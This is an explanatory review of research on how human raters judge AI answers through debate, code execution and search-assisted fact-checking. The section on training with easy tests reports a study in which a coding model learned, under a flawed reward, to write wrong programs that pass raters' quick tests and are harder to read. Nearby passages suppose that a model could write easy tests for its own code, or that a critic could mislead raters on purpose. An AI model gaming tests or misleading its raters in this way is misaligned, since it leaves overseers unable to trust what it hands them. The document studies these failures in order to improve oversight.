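Raters who know little about a topic can't rely on the truth to sound more convincing. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which language models argued for true or false claims. When people had low confidence in their initial answer, the models were as persuasive for falsehoods as for truths. False arguments were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth, but confidence was a poor way to identify those people, since 45% of the answers given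 with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

### Arguments for and against exam answers

Palod and colleagues tested two-sided explanations in which one model wrote the case for and against an answer, with no rebuttals. They recruited people who had finished high school and showed each one eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

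There were 25 people in each of five groups:

| What people saw with the answer | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 53.8% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Argument that it was right | 58.3% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 56.2% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
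| The model's full reasoning | 60.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |

False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If someone accepts five answers and two are wrong, their false trust is 40%.

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read the model's full reasoning were exactly as accurate as those who read both sides. The summary also led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than they did with the answer alone, and the full reasoning did the same, though only very slightly. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, while the other kinds mostly made people more trusting, but their figures don't support such a sharp distinction.

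Palod and colleagues' claim that explanations increased false trust has a similar problem, because the people who saw no explanation had the highest rate of false trust. They attribute this to those people's limited knowledge, but the other groups had the same background. On the simpler measure of how many wrong answers people accepted, only the one-sided argument did worse than no explanation, by less than four points.

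The samples are also too small to rank the explanations. Each group made about 200 judgements, so chance could easily produce a gap of nine or ten points in accuracy between two groups. The two-sided explanation led the one-sided one by about two points, or four judgements, and led the answer alone by under seven points. The most interesting difference, in the share of wrong answers accepted (46.9% against 58.0%), rests on only about 100 judgements per group and could also be due to chance. Palod and colleagues give no significance tests for these comparisons in their main text.

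It is still plausible that seeing the case against an answer makes people more willing to reject it, whether it is right or wrong, as happened when Si and colleagues showed people two-sided explanations.

### Contested claims and unfamiliar science

Judges in the story experiments knew nothing about the plot, so they started with no opinion, whereas raters often have opinions about the answers they check. Newer studies have used factual claims instead of stories. Jain and colleagues included a form of debate in their fact-checking trial, and two other teams measured what people believed before and after.

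Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each person judged whether a series of claims were true or false, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite scientific sources. The study included 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

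Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Consultancy left it almost unchanged, going from 61.4% to 60.0%, because the gains from consultants who argued for the right answer were offset by the losses from those who argued for the wrong one. Among judges who began with the right answer and heard a consultant argue against it, only 49.3% still had the right answer at the end. For those with mainstream views, the figure was 39.5%.

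Those people also benefited most from hearing an opposing side, and were 15 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics the gap was only about five points, because consultancy had improved their accuracy too, and it could be due to chance.

Debate made judges' confidence somewhat more realistic than consultancy did, but still not reliable. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, while someone who always said 50% would score 0.25.

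In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and science topics that few people know much about. In one example, people who think supersonic passenger planes never existed have to decide whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported early research. Five experiments involved 507 people, who each judged one case. The debaters had no hidden text to quote from and wrote at most 100 words per turn.

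Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The rise was statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence for debate than it looks. The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. The percentages also fit groups of only 92 and 80 people. If the groups were that small, 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing, and the nine-point gap between the groups' final scores could be chance.

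Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when several people judged the same debate and their votes were weighted by confidence. Carro and colleagues found no significant gain from combining the verdicts of AI judges.

### How often a single critic has to be right

Debate beat consultancy in most of these studies, but the consultant was wrong about half the time. A developer choosing between a debate and an ordinary critique needs to know how accurate the critic would have to be for the critique to do as well. Several of the studies report enough to estimate this. In Rahman and colleagues' data, judges were right 84% of the time after a right consultant and 37% after a wrong one. If p is the share of cases in which the consultant is right, consultancy matches debate's 70% when

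84p + 37(1 − p) = 70

which gives a p of about 70%. The same calculation for the other studies gives:

| Study | Accuracy when the single argument was right | When it was wrong | How often it must be right to match both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 87% | 35% | 60% |
| Palod and colleagues | 74% | 42% | 64% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 84% | 37% | 70% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | about 88% | 60% | about 86% |

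These are rough estimates. They assume that people would treat an adviser the same way however often it was right, when in practice they would probably trust a reliable one more. The figure for Palod and colleagues is also uncertain because their groups were small.

Still, the pattern makes sense. The threshold is highest where judges could see only what the advocates chose to quote and the quotations were guaranteed to be genuine. An opponent helps most there, because it can quote the passage that a single adviser would hide. Where the second side supplied only another explanation, a critic that was right two times in three was accurate enough to make the second side unnecessary.

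Many critics are more accurate than that on average, so showing both sides of every answer would often lower raters' accuracy. Showing both sides makes more sense when the critic is unsure. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker was right on 87.7% of all sentences but only 60.5% of those where it was least confident, and the lower figure is at or below every threshold in the table except the first. Adding an opponent also makes sense if a developer suspects that a critic is misleading raters on purpose, because the critic's past accuracy would then be weak evidence about its next critique.

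Reading time limits how widely debate can be used. Rahman and colleagues' sessions took about 11 minutes per claim, while the Google rater had 15 minutes per task to check a whole response containing many claims. In Michael and colleagues' study, debates between people were about two thirds as long as consultancies, but both took far longer to read than a critique with three comments.

The extra reading doesn't help a rater who can't check what either side says. Someone who doesn't know the physics gains little from two confidently presented derivations with different answers. Michael and colleagues expect debates about other subjects to need their own equivalent of the verified quotation, such as links to sources for open-ended questions. For computer programs, they suggest letting the debaters run the code.

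## Letting raters run code and tests

Raters can run code without help from debaters. They can call a function or open a web page, then compare the result with what the user asked for.

### What a run shows and what it hides

A rater who runs a program can see whether it crashes, prints the wrong total or draws a page whose buttons do nothing, even without following the code. Running the program can also show whether a critic's warning about a crash is true.

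Other faults don't show in the output a rater sees. Some, like those in the "/safedir" function, appear only on inputs that a rater may not think to try. A program that handles ten rows of data instantly may take hours on ten million. Poor design doesn't show either. If the same calculation appears in twelve places, the output is the same as if it appeared once, but the next programmer to change it has to find all twelve.

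*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared people's choices between pairs of code suggestions with those of AI judges. When developers picked code to insert into a file they were working on, they gave more weight to clarity than the AI judges did, and less to whether the code fitted its function. A rater who only runs the code could also neglect clarity.

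### Three passed tests and one failure

Testing has a more basic limit, which a short example shows. People are queuing for cinema tickets that cost 25 roubles, and each person has a single note of 25, 50 or 100. The clerk starts with no money. Can the clerk serve everyone in order and give the right change? Here is a plausible but wrong answer, made up for illustration:

```python
def can_sell(queue):
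    till = 0
    for note in queue:
        change = note - 25
        if change > till:
            return "NO"
        till += 25
    return "YES"
```

A rater might try a queue that works, one where the clerk can't change a large note, and one where the first customer already needs change. The function passes all three tests and fails on a fourth queue:

| Queue | Correct answer | Function's answer |
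|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 50 | YES | YES |
| 25, 100 | NO | NO |
| 50, 25 | NO | NO |
| 25, 50, 50 | NO | YES |

In the fourth queue, the clerk gives the first customer's 25 to the second customer as change and is left with a single 50-rouble note. The third customer needs 25 back, which the clerk doesn't have. The function tracks only the total, so it treats the 50 roubles in the till as enough.

Programmers often measure test coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. The first three tests run every line of this function, so coverage is 100%. They still miss the fault, because the function lacks code to keep track of the notes, and coverage counts only the lines that exist.

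Nor does luck help much. No queue of one or two people reveals the fault, and only one of the 27 possible queues of three does. If a fault shows up on a share q of inputs, the chance that k randomly chosen tests all miss it is

(1 − q)ᵏ

If q is 1/27, three random tests miss the fault 89% of the time, and twenty miss it 47% of the time. A rater who thinks about which notes are in the till will find it much sooner. But a rater's tests may be worse than random ones at finding faults if training has favoured programs that pass the tests raters tend to write.

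### Training on easy tests

The ticket problem comes from APPS, a collection of difficult programming problems that Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used in their 2024 study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They first trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small programming model, to imitate the collection's reference solutions, then trained it further with PPO.

The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they based the reward on tests instead. Raters in a pilot had often judged programs by writing simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, without large numbers or long strings. The researchers therefore rewarded the model when its program passed the problem's two easiest APPS tests, which were the two that programs from the model's earlier version had passed most often. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, almost as high as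 the correlation between two raters' verdicts (0.63). The correlation between a program's actual correctness and raters' verdicts was lower, at 0.49.

Ten computer science or electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python, then judged programs from before and after this training. They had ten minutes for each program, could run it on their own test cases, and didn't know which version of the model had written it. A correct verdict given with full confidence earned $9, and a wrong one earned $1. The researchers disabled copying so that nobody could paste the code into ChatGPT. To establish which programs were correct, they ran all the APPS tests, about 34 per problem, which people had written without a time limit.

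| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs that raters accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| All verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

Raters approved 14.3 percentage points more of the model's programs after the training, although barely more of them were correct. The raters took slightly longer over the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, so they hadn't become careless. Nine of the ten judged the trained model's programs less accurately, but with so few raters the result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

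The first column is discouraging too. Even before the training, raters who could run the code accepted almost three in ten wrong programs.

Wen and colleagues ran a second experiment without code, in which 35 people had three minutes to check an answer against a long passage. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% after the answering model was trained with one reward model, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another.

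#### How wrong programs passed raters' tests

Wrong programs from the earlier version typically failed the first test a rater wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of a rater's tests. One program passed all four of its rater's tests, which left the rater certain it was correct, though it passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests. If the rater's tests had been equally hard and independent of one another, the program would have passed all four about once in 200 attempts. The rater's tests were clearly much easier than the APPS tests, even though tests of one program tend to pass or fail together and the researchers chose this case to illustrate the problem.

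The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that raters look for first. On the ticket problem, the earlier version's program read the two previous notes without checking that both existed. Raters saw this flaw by reading the line. The trained model's program included the check, so the rater wrote five tests instead. The program was incorrect but passed all five.

Finally, the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branches and loops. In one pair, the earlier version put its main logic in a short function called `check`, where a rater could easily find the error. The trained version used nested loops, and the rater relied on tests instead. Training had therefore made reading the code less useful and pushed raters towards testing, which the reward already favoured.

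When the researchers instead rewarded programs only for passing every APPS test, the model became more accurate, and raters' acceptance of wrong programs rose much less. So the problem was rewarding programs for passing two easy tests, not using tests in general.

#### Objections to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that faults in the training setup produced much of the reported effect. Their main objection is that, in the experiment with passages, the model was given only the beginning of each passage and the reward model was given none of it. The beginning was too little to determine the answer in 86–88% of cases. When they used the full text, a newer model and different prompts, training raised accuracy to over 70%. They didn't repeat the tests with human raters.

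The objections to the programming experiment are weaker. Chandna and colleagues found that the setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is harder to read. But Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if these issues explained most of the effect on programs. The original researchers reply that they deliberately made the reward flawed to imitate flawed supervision, and that shortened inputs are common in practice.

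The programming result still shows that a model can get better at passing quick human tests without getting better at programming. It is much weaker evidence of how often ordinary chatbot training has this effect, because the researchers chose a reward that depended on two easy tests. Every rater could also run code, so the experiment can't show how many more wrong programs they would have accepted if they had only read the code.

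### Voting after running the code

*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger collection of judgements, but it leaves the same question open. The judgements come from a public website where people compare programs written by two anonymous models. A user types a request, and the site runs both programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can't damage anything else. It shows the results only when both have finished, so that users don't favour the faster model. Users can click through a web page, play a game or edit the code before voting for one program, a tie or "both bad".

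In one example, a user wanted a website with a photo gallery. The code for both programs looked reasonable, but only one produced an attractive, working grid of pictures.

The site collected more than 14,000 conversations in five months, from over 500 internet addresses. Most participants were unpaid members of the public who had heard of it through open-source communities. The researchers also recruited 15 volunteers with programming experience, gave them guidelines and asked them to vary their requests. After removing conversations that had fewer than two exchanges or in which no code was run, they had 4,731 votes on ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

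Of 5,557 recorded sessions in which users tested a web page, game or other interactive result, 72.0% lasted 30 seconds or less and only 5.5% lasted over two minutes. Thirty seconds is enough to notice a blank page or an ugly layout, but hardly enough to find out whether a form loses data when two people submit it at once. In one session, the user picked a date and created a test event in an event-planning app, then asked for more colour and emojis.

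Zhuo and colleagues argue that people need to run code to judge it reliably. The votes they collected can't prove this, because they excluded conversations in which no code was run and report no comparison between people who ran the code and people who only read it. Most requests also had no ground truth, so a vote shows which program someone preferred after seeing it run, but not whether they chose the correct one.

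The researchers did make the comparison with AI judges, having fifteen models predict how people had voted, once from the code alone and once with the results of running it as well. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 54.6% to 63.8% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 56.7% to 62.3%. Guessing among the three possible outcomes would give about 33%. Two versions of InternVL3 got worse, one falling from 57.3% to 46.8%. For most models, the largest gain was on requests for diagrams, which are hard to picture from code. All but one gained more on problem-solving tasks than on web pages, although the paper describes the problem-solving gains as smaller.

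This is good evidence that what people saw on screen influenced their votes, but weak evidence that it made the votes more accurate. An AI judge that sees the same screens as the voters should predict their votes better even if both miss the same bug.

### Making it easier to run code

One small controlled experiment tested whether easier access to a program's results helps people judge it. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave 17 people, mostly students, an editor with an AI assistant built on the model text-davinci-003. For eight of them, the editor also offered live programming, which displays the values of variables beside each line and updates them after every change. The other nine had a Run button and could add print statements. Both groups could run code, but live programming made it much easier to see what the code was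 doing.

Each person had ten minutes per task to choose among five AI suggestions and correct the chosen code if necessary. One task was to find the most common pair of adjacent letters in a string, breaking ties alphabetically, and none of the five suggestions was correct. The other was to compute statistics from a table about dogs and fill in missing values, and two suggestions were correct.

All six failures to judge the suggestions properly happened in the group without live values. On the letter task, three people handed in wrong code without realising it. One never ran it. The other two tested a single suggestion on the supplied string and missed that two pairs were tied. One of these two also relied on the suggestion's opening comment, which was wrong that the code settled ties alphabetically.

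On the table task, three people ran out of time before they could judge the suggestions. One had added a print statement to each suggestion in turn and lost track, saying "I forgot which ones looked decent".

Five of the eight people with live values found the tie by looking at the intermediate counts, which showed two pairs with the same number. Only one person in the other group found it that way. The final output was a single plausible pair of letters, so nothing in it suggested a problem. A similar display might help with the ticket function. After the queue 25, 25, 50, it would show the till as the number 75, which might prompt a rater to ask which notes are in it.

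The result is promising but uncertain. On each task, chance could easily explain the gap between the groups (p = 0.206). Five of the nine people without live values failed at least once, compared with none of the eight who had them. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, but this comparison was unplanned and combines two different kinds of failure.

The evidence on effort is better. People with live values spent 14% of their time on the table task reading the list of suggestions, compared with 30% for the others, and found the task less demanding and less frustrating. They didn't find the letter task any less demanding or frustrating, probably because they had to repair the code as well as judge it.

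Ferdowsi and colleagues tested short, self-contained programs. In a large project, a rater may have to install other software, prepare data and pick out the relevant values from thousands before a live display is useful.

### When the test is wrong

Tests can also make a rater reject a correct program. If the letter task hadn't specified how to handle ties, a test that accepts only the alphabetically first pair would fail a program that returns the other tied pair, although both satisfy the request. Tests can also require a particular error message or function name that nobody asked for.

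Some raters' tests are mistaken. During a practice stage, Wen and colleagues dropped people who gave programs input in the wrong format and then marked the programs wrong. The remaining raters probably still rejected many correct programs. Before the training, 31.3% of all their verdicts were wrong, as were 29.6% of their verdicts on incorrect programs, so their error rate on correct programs was probably similar. This inference is rough because the two figures cover somewhat different sets of programs.

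A faulty test in a shared collection does more harm than one rater's mistake because it rejects the same correct solutions every time. Like any error that raters share, this can train the policy to follow the wrong rule. Raters also may not think to question a test result because it looks objective.

Running a test on a known correct solution is a useful first check of the test. If the solution fails, either the test or the solution is wrong. But even if it passes, the test may still reject other correct solutions, because this one may happen to break ties or word its error messages as the test requires. Trying several correct solutions by different programmers would reveal more of these faults. When a program fails a test, the rater needs to see the input, the program's output and the expected output, and be able to report that the test is wrong.

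### Who should write the tests

Passing a test is evidence that a program is correct only to the extent that a wrong program would have failed it. Suppose 50 of 100 programs are wrong, and every correct program passes. If an independent set of tests catches 30 of the wrong ones, 70 programs pass and 71% of those are correct. If a weaker set catches only 5, 95 programs pass and 53% of those are correct, barely above the 50% that were correct before testing.

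Tests that the policy writes for its own program are likely to resemble the weaker set. A model that treats the till as a single sum will probably not test the queue 25, 50, 50, and if it does, it may record "YES" as the correct answer. The program then passes the test because both contain the same mistake. The false comment about alphabetical ties caused a similar problem, because a reader took its description of what the code should have done as evidence that the code did it.

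Training can make this worse. If raters reward programs that come with passing tests, the policy can learn to write easier tests, even if nobody intends it. The policy's tests still show how to call the program, and a failure is useful because it reveals that the program's behavior doesn't match the test. A pass is weak evidence until someone has checked what the tests cover.

Tests are better when someone who has not seen the answer writes them from the user's request. A rater could write them before opening the program, so that its structure and comments don't suggest what to try. But in ten minutes most people will write only a few simple cases, which are the cases that the reward in the 2024 experiment imitated. A developer can add a larger set, written without time pressure, and keep it hidden from the policy.

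Another model could suggest unusual inputs while a person decides the right output for each. This suits the ticket problem, where thinking of the input 25, 50, 50 is hard but working out the answer takes seconds. Using a different model is only a partial safeguard, because models can share misunderstandings, but the person's answer provides a separate check.

When nobody can work out a program's output by hand, the tester can write a second version that is slow but simple and compare the two on many random inputs. A version of the ticket function that counts each kind of note would disagree with the faulty one on the first queue that runs out of 25s in this way. The comparison works only if the simple version is correct and the inputs are realistic. A rater still has to read the code for flaws that don't affect its output.

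## Letting raters search for evidence

Raters need documents to check a claim about history or medicine, because they can't test it by running it, as they can with code. They can search for these documents themselves, or a program can search first and show them what it found.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

A long answer can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, so fact-checkers usually split it up. The assistant that Jain and colleagues built from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, takes one sentence at a time and follows five steps:

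1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for evidence for and against each claim. Each query returns about five results, with a short extract from each page.
3. It selects the most relevant extracts and quotes them word for word.
4. It explains whether each claim is accurate, citing the quotations, and gives a verdict.
5. It combines the verdicts. The sentence counts as accurate only if every claim in it does.

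Jain and colleagues give an example of the assistant's output for a sentence about strawberries. The assistant splits the sentence into two claims, that strawberries contain vitamin C and that the amount is a significant part of a person's daily need. It quotes a health page that gives an adult's daily need as 40 mg and a US government database that lists 58.8 mg per 100 g of strawberries. It then rates both claims accurate.

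Another of its quotations, from a scientific article, complicates the second verdict. It gives the vitamin C content of fresh strawberries as 5 to 50 mg per 100 g. At the low end, 100 g would supply only an eighth of the daily need. The assistant cites this article for the first claim but uses only the 58.8 mg figure for the second. The verdict is probably still right, but a rater who read only the explanation wouldn't know how widely the sources differ.

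Splitting can lose meaning that depends on other sentences. Another of the researchers' examples is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae," which nobody can check without knowing that the elements are phosphorus and nitrogen. Splitting can also lose the connection between two claims. If an answer says a company lost money because it moved its factory, both events may have happened even though the move didn't cause the loss. Even a good split won't include a claim about something the answer left out, such as a drug's dangerous side effect.

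A search can miss the right document or return several pages that copy the same mistake. If it finds nothing, the claim may be false, or it may be true but obscure. Jain and colleagues let raters choose "unsupported" but scored that choice as "inaccurate". Raters who honestly reported finding no evidence for a true sentence therefore lost the point.

Requiring exact quotations stops the assistant from inventing evidence. But a real quotation can come from an unreliable site, describe a different year or leave out an important qualification in the next sentence. Whether the claim is true can also be a matter of degree, since there is no exact point at which an amount of vitamin C becomes "significant".

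Small error rates add up when the verdicts are combined across a long answer. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects a share f of true claims, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it rejects at least one claim in an answer with n true claims is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f, the chance of wrongly flagging a correct claim, is 2%, an answer with 30 correct claims has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm. Reporting the share of claims that pass avoids this problem but can hide a serious error. An answer with 29 correct claims and one wrong drug dose would score 97%.

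Time is the main limit when raters search for evidence themselves. If a 500-word response contains 30 claims, a Google rater with 15 minutes per task has 30 seconds to check each one.

OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) attached quotations to their answers so that raters could compare each answer with its evidence. In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues published the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which automates the checking. It splits a long response into single facts and uses search results to label each one supported, unsupported or irrelevant.

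Jain and colleagues based their assistant partly on SAFE, but Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had less success with it. In *Confirmation bias*, they adapted SAFE to hard questions about law, surgery and an invented language, and found it no more accurate than asking a model directly. They had written or altered the questions so that searching for the exact wording would not find the answers. Checking each claim separately may help less when the difficulty is in applying a rule to a case than when a document states the answer.

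### Sending uncertain sentences to people

Jain and colleagues tested their assistant on 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, had written for users in late 2023 and early 2024. They used the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as the ground truth for each sentence. They left out sentences that any of the three thought needed no checking.

The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and discarded outputs with formatting errors, which left about 33. The most common verdict became the AI's rating, and the share of outputs that agreed with it became the AI's confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 outputs called a sentence accurate, the AI's rating was "accurate" with 61% confidence.

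Overall, the AI was more accurate than individual unassisted raters (87.7% against 75.1%). But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right on 60.5%, while the majority vote of unassisted raters was right on 71.3%.

A developer can therefore use routing, which means accepting the AI's verdict when the AI is confident and sending the other sentences to people. The AI got about 169 of the 280 uncertain sentences right, and the raters' majority vote got about 200 right. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% to 89.3%.

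Routing can't correct mistakes the AI makes confidently, because no rater sees them. The published percentages imply that the AI misjudged about 236 sentences, and that about 125 of those were among the 1,638 it kept. Even perfect raters would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. Sending more sentences to raters would expose more of these mistakes, but the AI was more accurate than the raters at higher confidence levels, so the raters would also have introduced new errors.

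The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences. They had no separate set to calibrate it on, so the gain may partly come from picking a threshold that happened to suit this set. A range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone, so the whole gain was probably not luck. Still, a developer applying the same threshold to new answers would probably see a somewhat smaller improvement.

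### Nine kinds of help

To find out what would help people with the uncertain sentences, Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with none. All the raters could search the web themselves. One group also saw the assistant's search results, and another saw those results and the quotations the assistant had selected. Six groups saw different combinations of the assistant's reasoning, verdicts and confidence, some with the quotations. The last group saw two full outputs supporting opposite verdicts.

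The table shows individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences for the main comparisons. The 45% is calculated from the other published figures.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help from the assistant | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
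| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing outputs | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

(The 71.3% in the first row matches the majority's accuracy on all 280 sentences only by coincidence.)

The assistant was right on 60.5% of these sentences, so the two figures for quotations should combine to the overall accuracy in that row. They do:

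0.605 × 79.3 + 0.395 × 64.0 = 73.3

The same calculation gives 67.4% for unassisted raters, which fits the 67.3% in the study's statistical results. One of the study's chart captions gives 69.3%, apparently by mistake. With that figure, quotations would have improved accuracy by only four points rather than six.

Quotations were the only kind of help that significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). This is encouraging but not conclusive, because with nine comparisons there is a roughly one in five chance that at least one would look this strong even if none of the help worked. Raters with quotations also did significantly better than those who saw opposing outputs or a verdict with its confidence, but not significantly better than the other six assisted groups.

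Selecting the relevant passages may have been the useful part of the assistant's work. Raters who saw only the search results took longer than any other group, probably because they had the most to read, and were barely more accurate than those without help. But the gap between search results alone and search results with quotations could be due to chance.

Showing raters the assistant's verdicts and reasoning caused the over-reliance described earlier. An assistant can find a good passage and then misread it, but a rater who sees only the passage may still read it correctly. Si and colleagues found a similar advantage for source paragraphs over explanations when GPT-3.5 was wrong.

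Quotations could still mislead raters. Jain and colleagues divided the sentences by whether the assistant's final verdict was right, not by whether its quotations were sound. When the verdict was wrong, some quotations may have contained the answer, while others may have supported the wrong verdict. The 64.0% average could combine gains from the helpful quotations with losses from the misleading ones.

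#### Paying raters for accuracy

The researchers also offered to double raters' hourly pay if they judged at least six sentences and got at least 80% of them right. The bonus slowed raters down but didn't significantly improve overall accuracy. Accuracy went from 67.3% to 68.9% for unassisted raters and from 73.3% to 72.4% for raters with quotations. When both groups could earn the bonus, the advantage of quotations was no longer significant.

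On sentences that the AI got wrong, the bonus raised unassisted raters' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%, though this only just reached significance (p = 0.049). It didn't reduce over-reliance among raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts, so they evidently needed something other than a stronger incentive.

### How much of the gain came from practice?

Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings with quotations and took a majority vote on each of the 280 uncertain sentences. The majority was right on 84.5% of them. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%.

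The raters' high accuracy with quotations may be partly due to practice, as the researchers acknowledge. The 89.3% came from the first round of unassisted ratings, whereas everyone who had taken part in an earlier experiment could join the later round with quotations, so some of those raters had more practice.

A third wave of experiments gives a better idea of what practice alone can do. Raters came from the same pool, and many had gained experience on this task or on similar ones for other teams. They judged all 1,918 sentences, but the figures below use their majority votes only on the 280 uncertain ones and the AI's verdicts on the others:

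| What practised raters saw | Overall accuracy with routing |
|---|---|
| No help from the assistant | 90.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| The same, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

Routing to practised raters who had no help was one point more accurate than routing to the first group, even with fewer votes per sentence. Practice could therefore account for about half of the earlier two-point gain. This estimate is rough because the third wave took place later, and its raters may have been more experienced than the second-wave raters who worked with quotations.

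Quotations no longer made a significant difference to these raters. The full output lowered their individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Leaving out the confidence made the drop smaller and no longer statistically significant.

One possible explanation is that practised raters had learned to find the evidence themselves. Unassisted raters could search the web, so the quotations may mainly have helped people who didn't yet know what to look for. If so, quotations would be most useful to new raters or on unfamiliar subjects. The study didn't test this, and practised raters may instead have needed better evidence than this assistant could find.

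A developer who uses routing would need to repeat these comparisons as raters improve and models change.

### Twenty minutes of research

Giving people much more time to search doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers in the UK answer 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language.

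Participants first gave their own estimate of which answer was right. They then read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, knowing that it was usually but not always correct. They spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, recorded their screens, and could not use other AI systems. The base pay was $17.50 per question.

After this research, participants were right 74% of the time, while GPT-4 itself was right 75%. The research also made them more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Offering the second wave of participants another $15 for each correct answer didn't prevent this.

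Recchia and colleagues attribute the misplaced confidence to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what they already believe. For example, an explanation of a contract dispute might cite a real legal rule but apply it to the wrong person. A rater who looked up the rule and found it was real could become more confident in the conclusion without having checked whether the rule applied to that person.

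Half the participants also received questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. One suggestion, for a translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry," was to look up the exact meanings of the two Lojban verbs that distinguished the answers. This was sensible, but experts judged only about 40% of GPT-4's suggestions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Participants who received the suggestions were right 73% of the time, no better than those who did not.

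A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answer and also averaged 73%, but their individual results varied much more. The best two were right on about 90% and 88% of the questions, more than any of the 106 people who had seen the answer. Two others scored 50% and 58%.

Four unusual results are too few to establish that GPT-4 held back the best researchers and helped the worst, although the spread fits that explanation. The ten were also recruited separately from the randomised groups. The larger groups provide firmer evidence that motivated people can research an AI's answer at length and still end up about as accurate as the AI.

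These questions were harder to settle from a single passage than many of the sentences in Jain and colleagues' study. The participants also saw a full argument before searching, while the most successful form of help in the Google DeepMind study left out the assistant's argument.

### When references make an answer look better

Raters often get their evidence from citations in the answer itself. A citation can help a rater check a claim, but it can also make the answer look well researched to someone who never opens the source.

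For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes in seven weeks through a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous AI systems that can search the web. They added features such as the number of citations to the standard formula for predicting preferences to see which features went with winning votes.

Users tended to favour answers with more citations. The coefficient for citation count was 0.209, so in an otherwise even comparison, an advantage of one standard deviation in citations would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%.

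The researchers then checked whether the cited pages supported the text. For about 800 conversations, they had a language model split the answers into claims and label each cited page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, each corresponding to about a 57% chance of winning. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

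In some of the irrelevant cases, the answer cited a page on a related subject, and in others it claimed slightly more than the page supported. These mismatches are easy to miss without reading the source, and users apparently gave irrelevant citations almost as much credit as useful ones.

These findings are correlational, so they don't show that adding an irrelevant citation would win votes. Answers with more citations may also be better in other ways, and the language model may have mislabelled some sources. The voters were members of the public with their own reasons for asking questions, so trained raters might behave differently. Still, the result is what one would expect when people have little time to open links.

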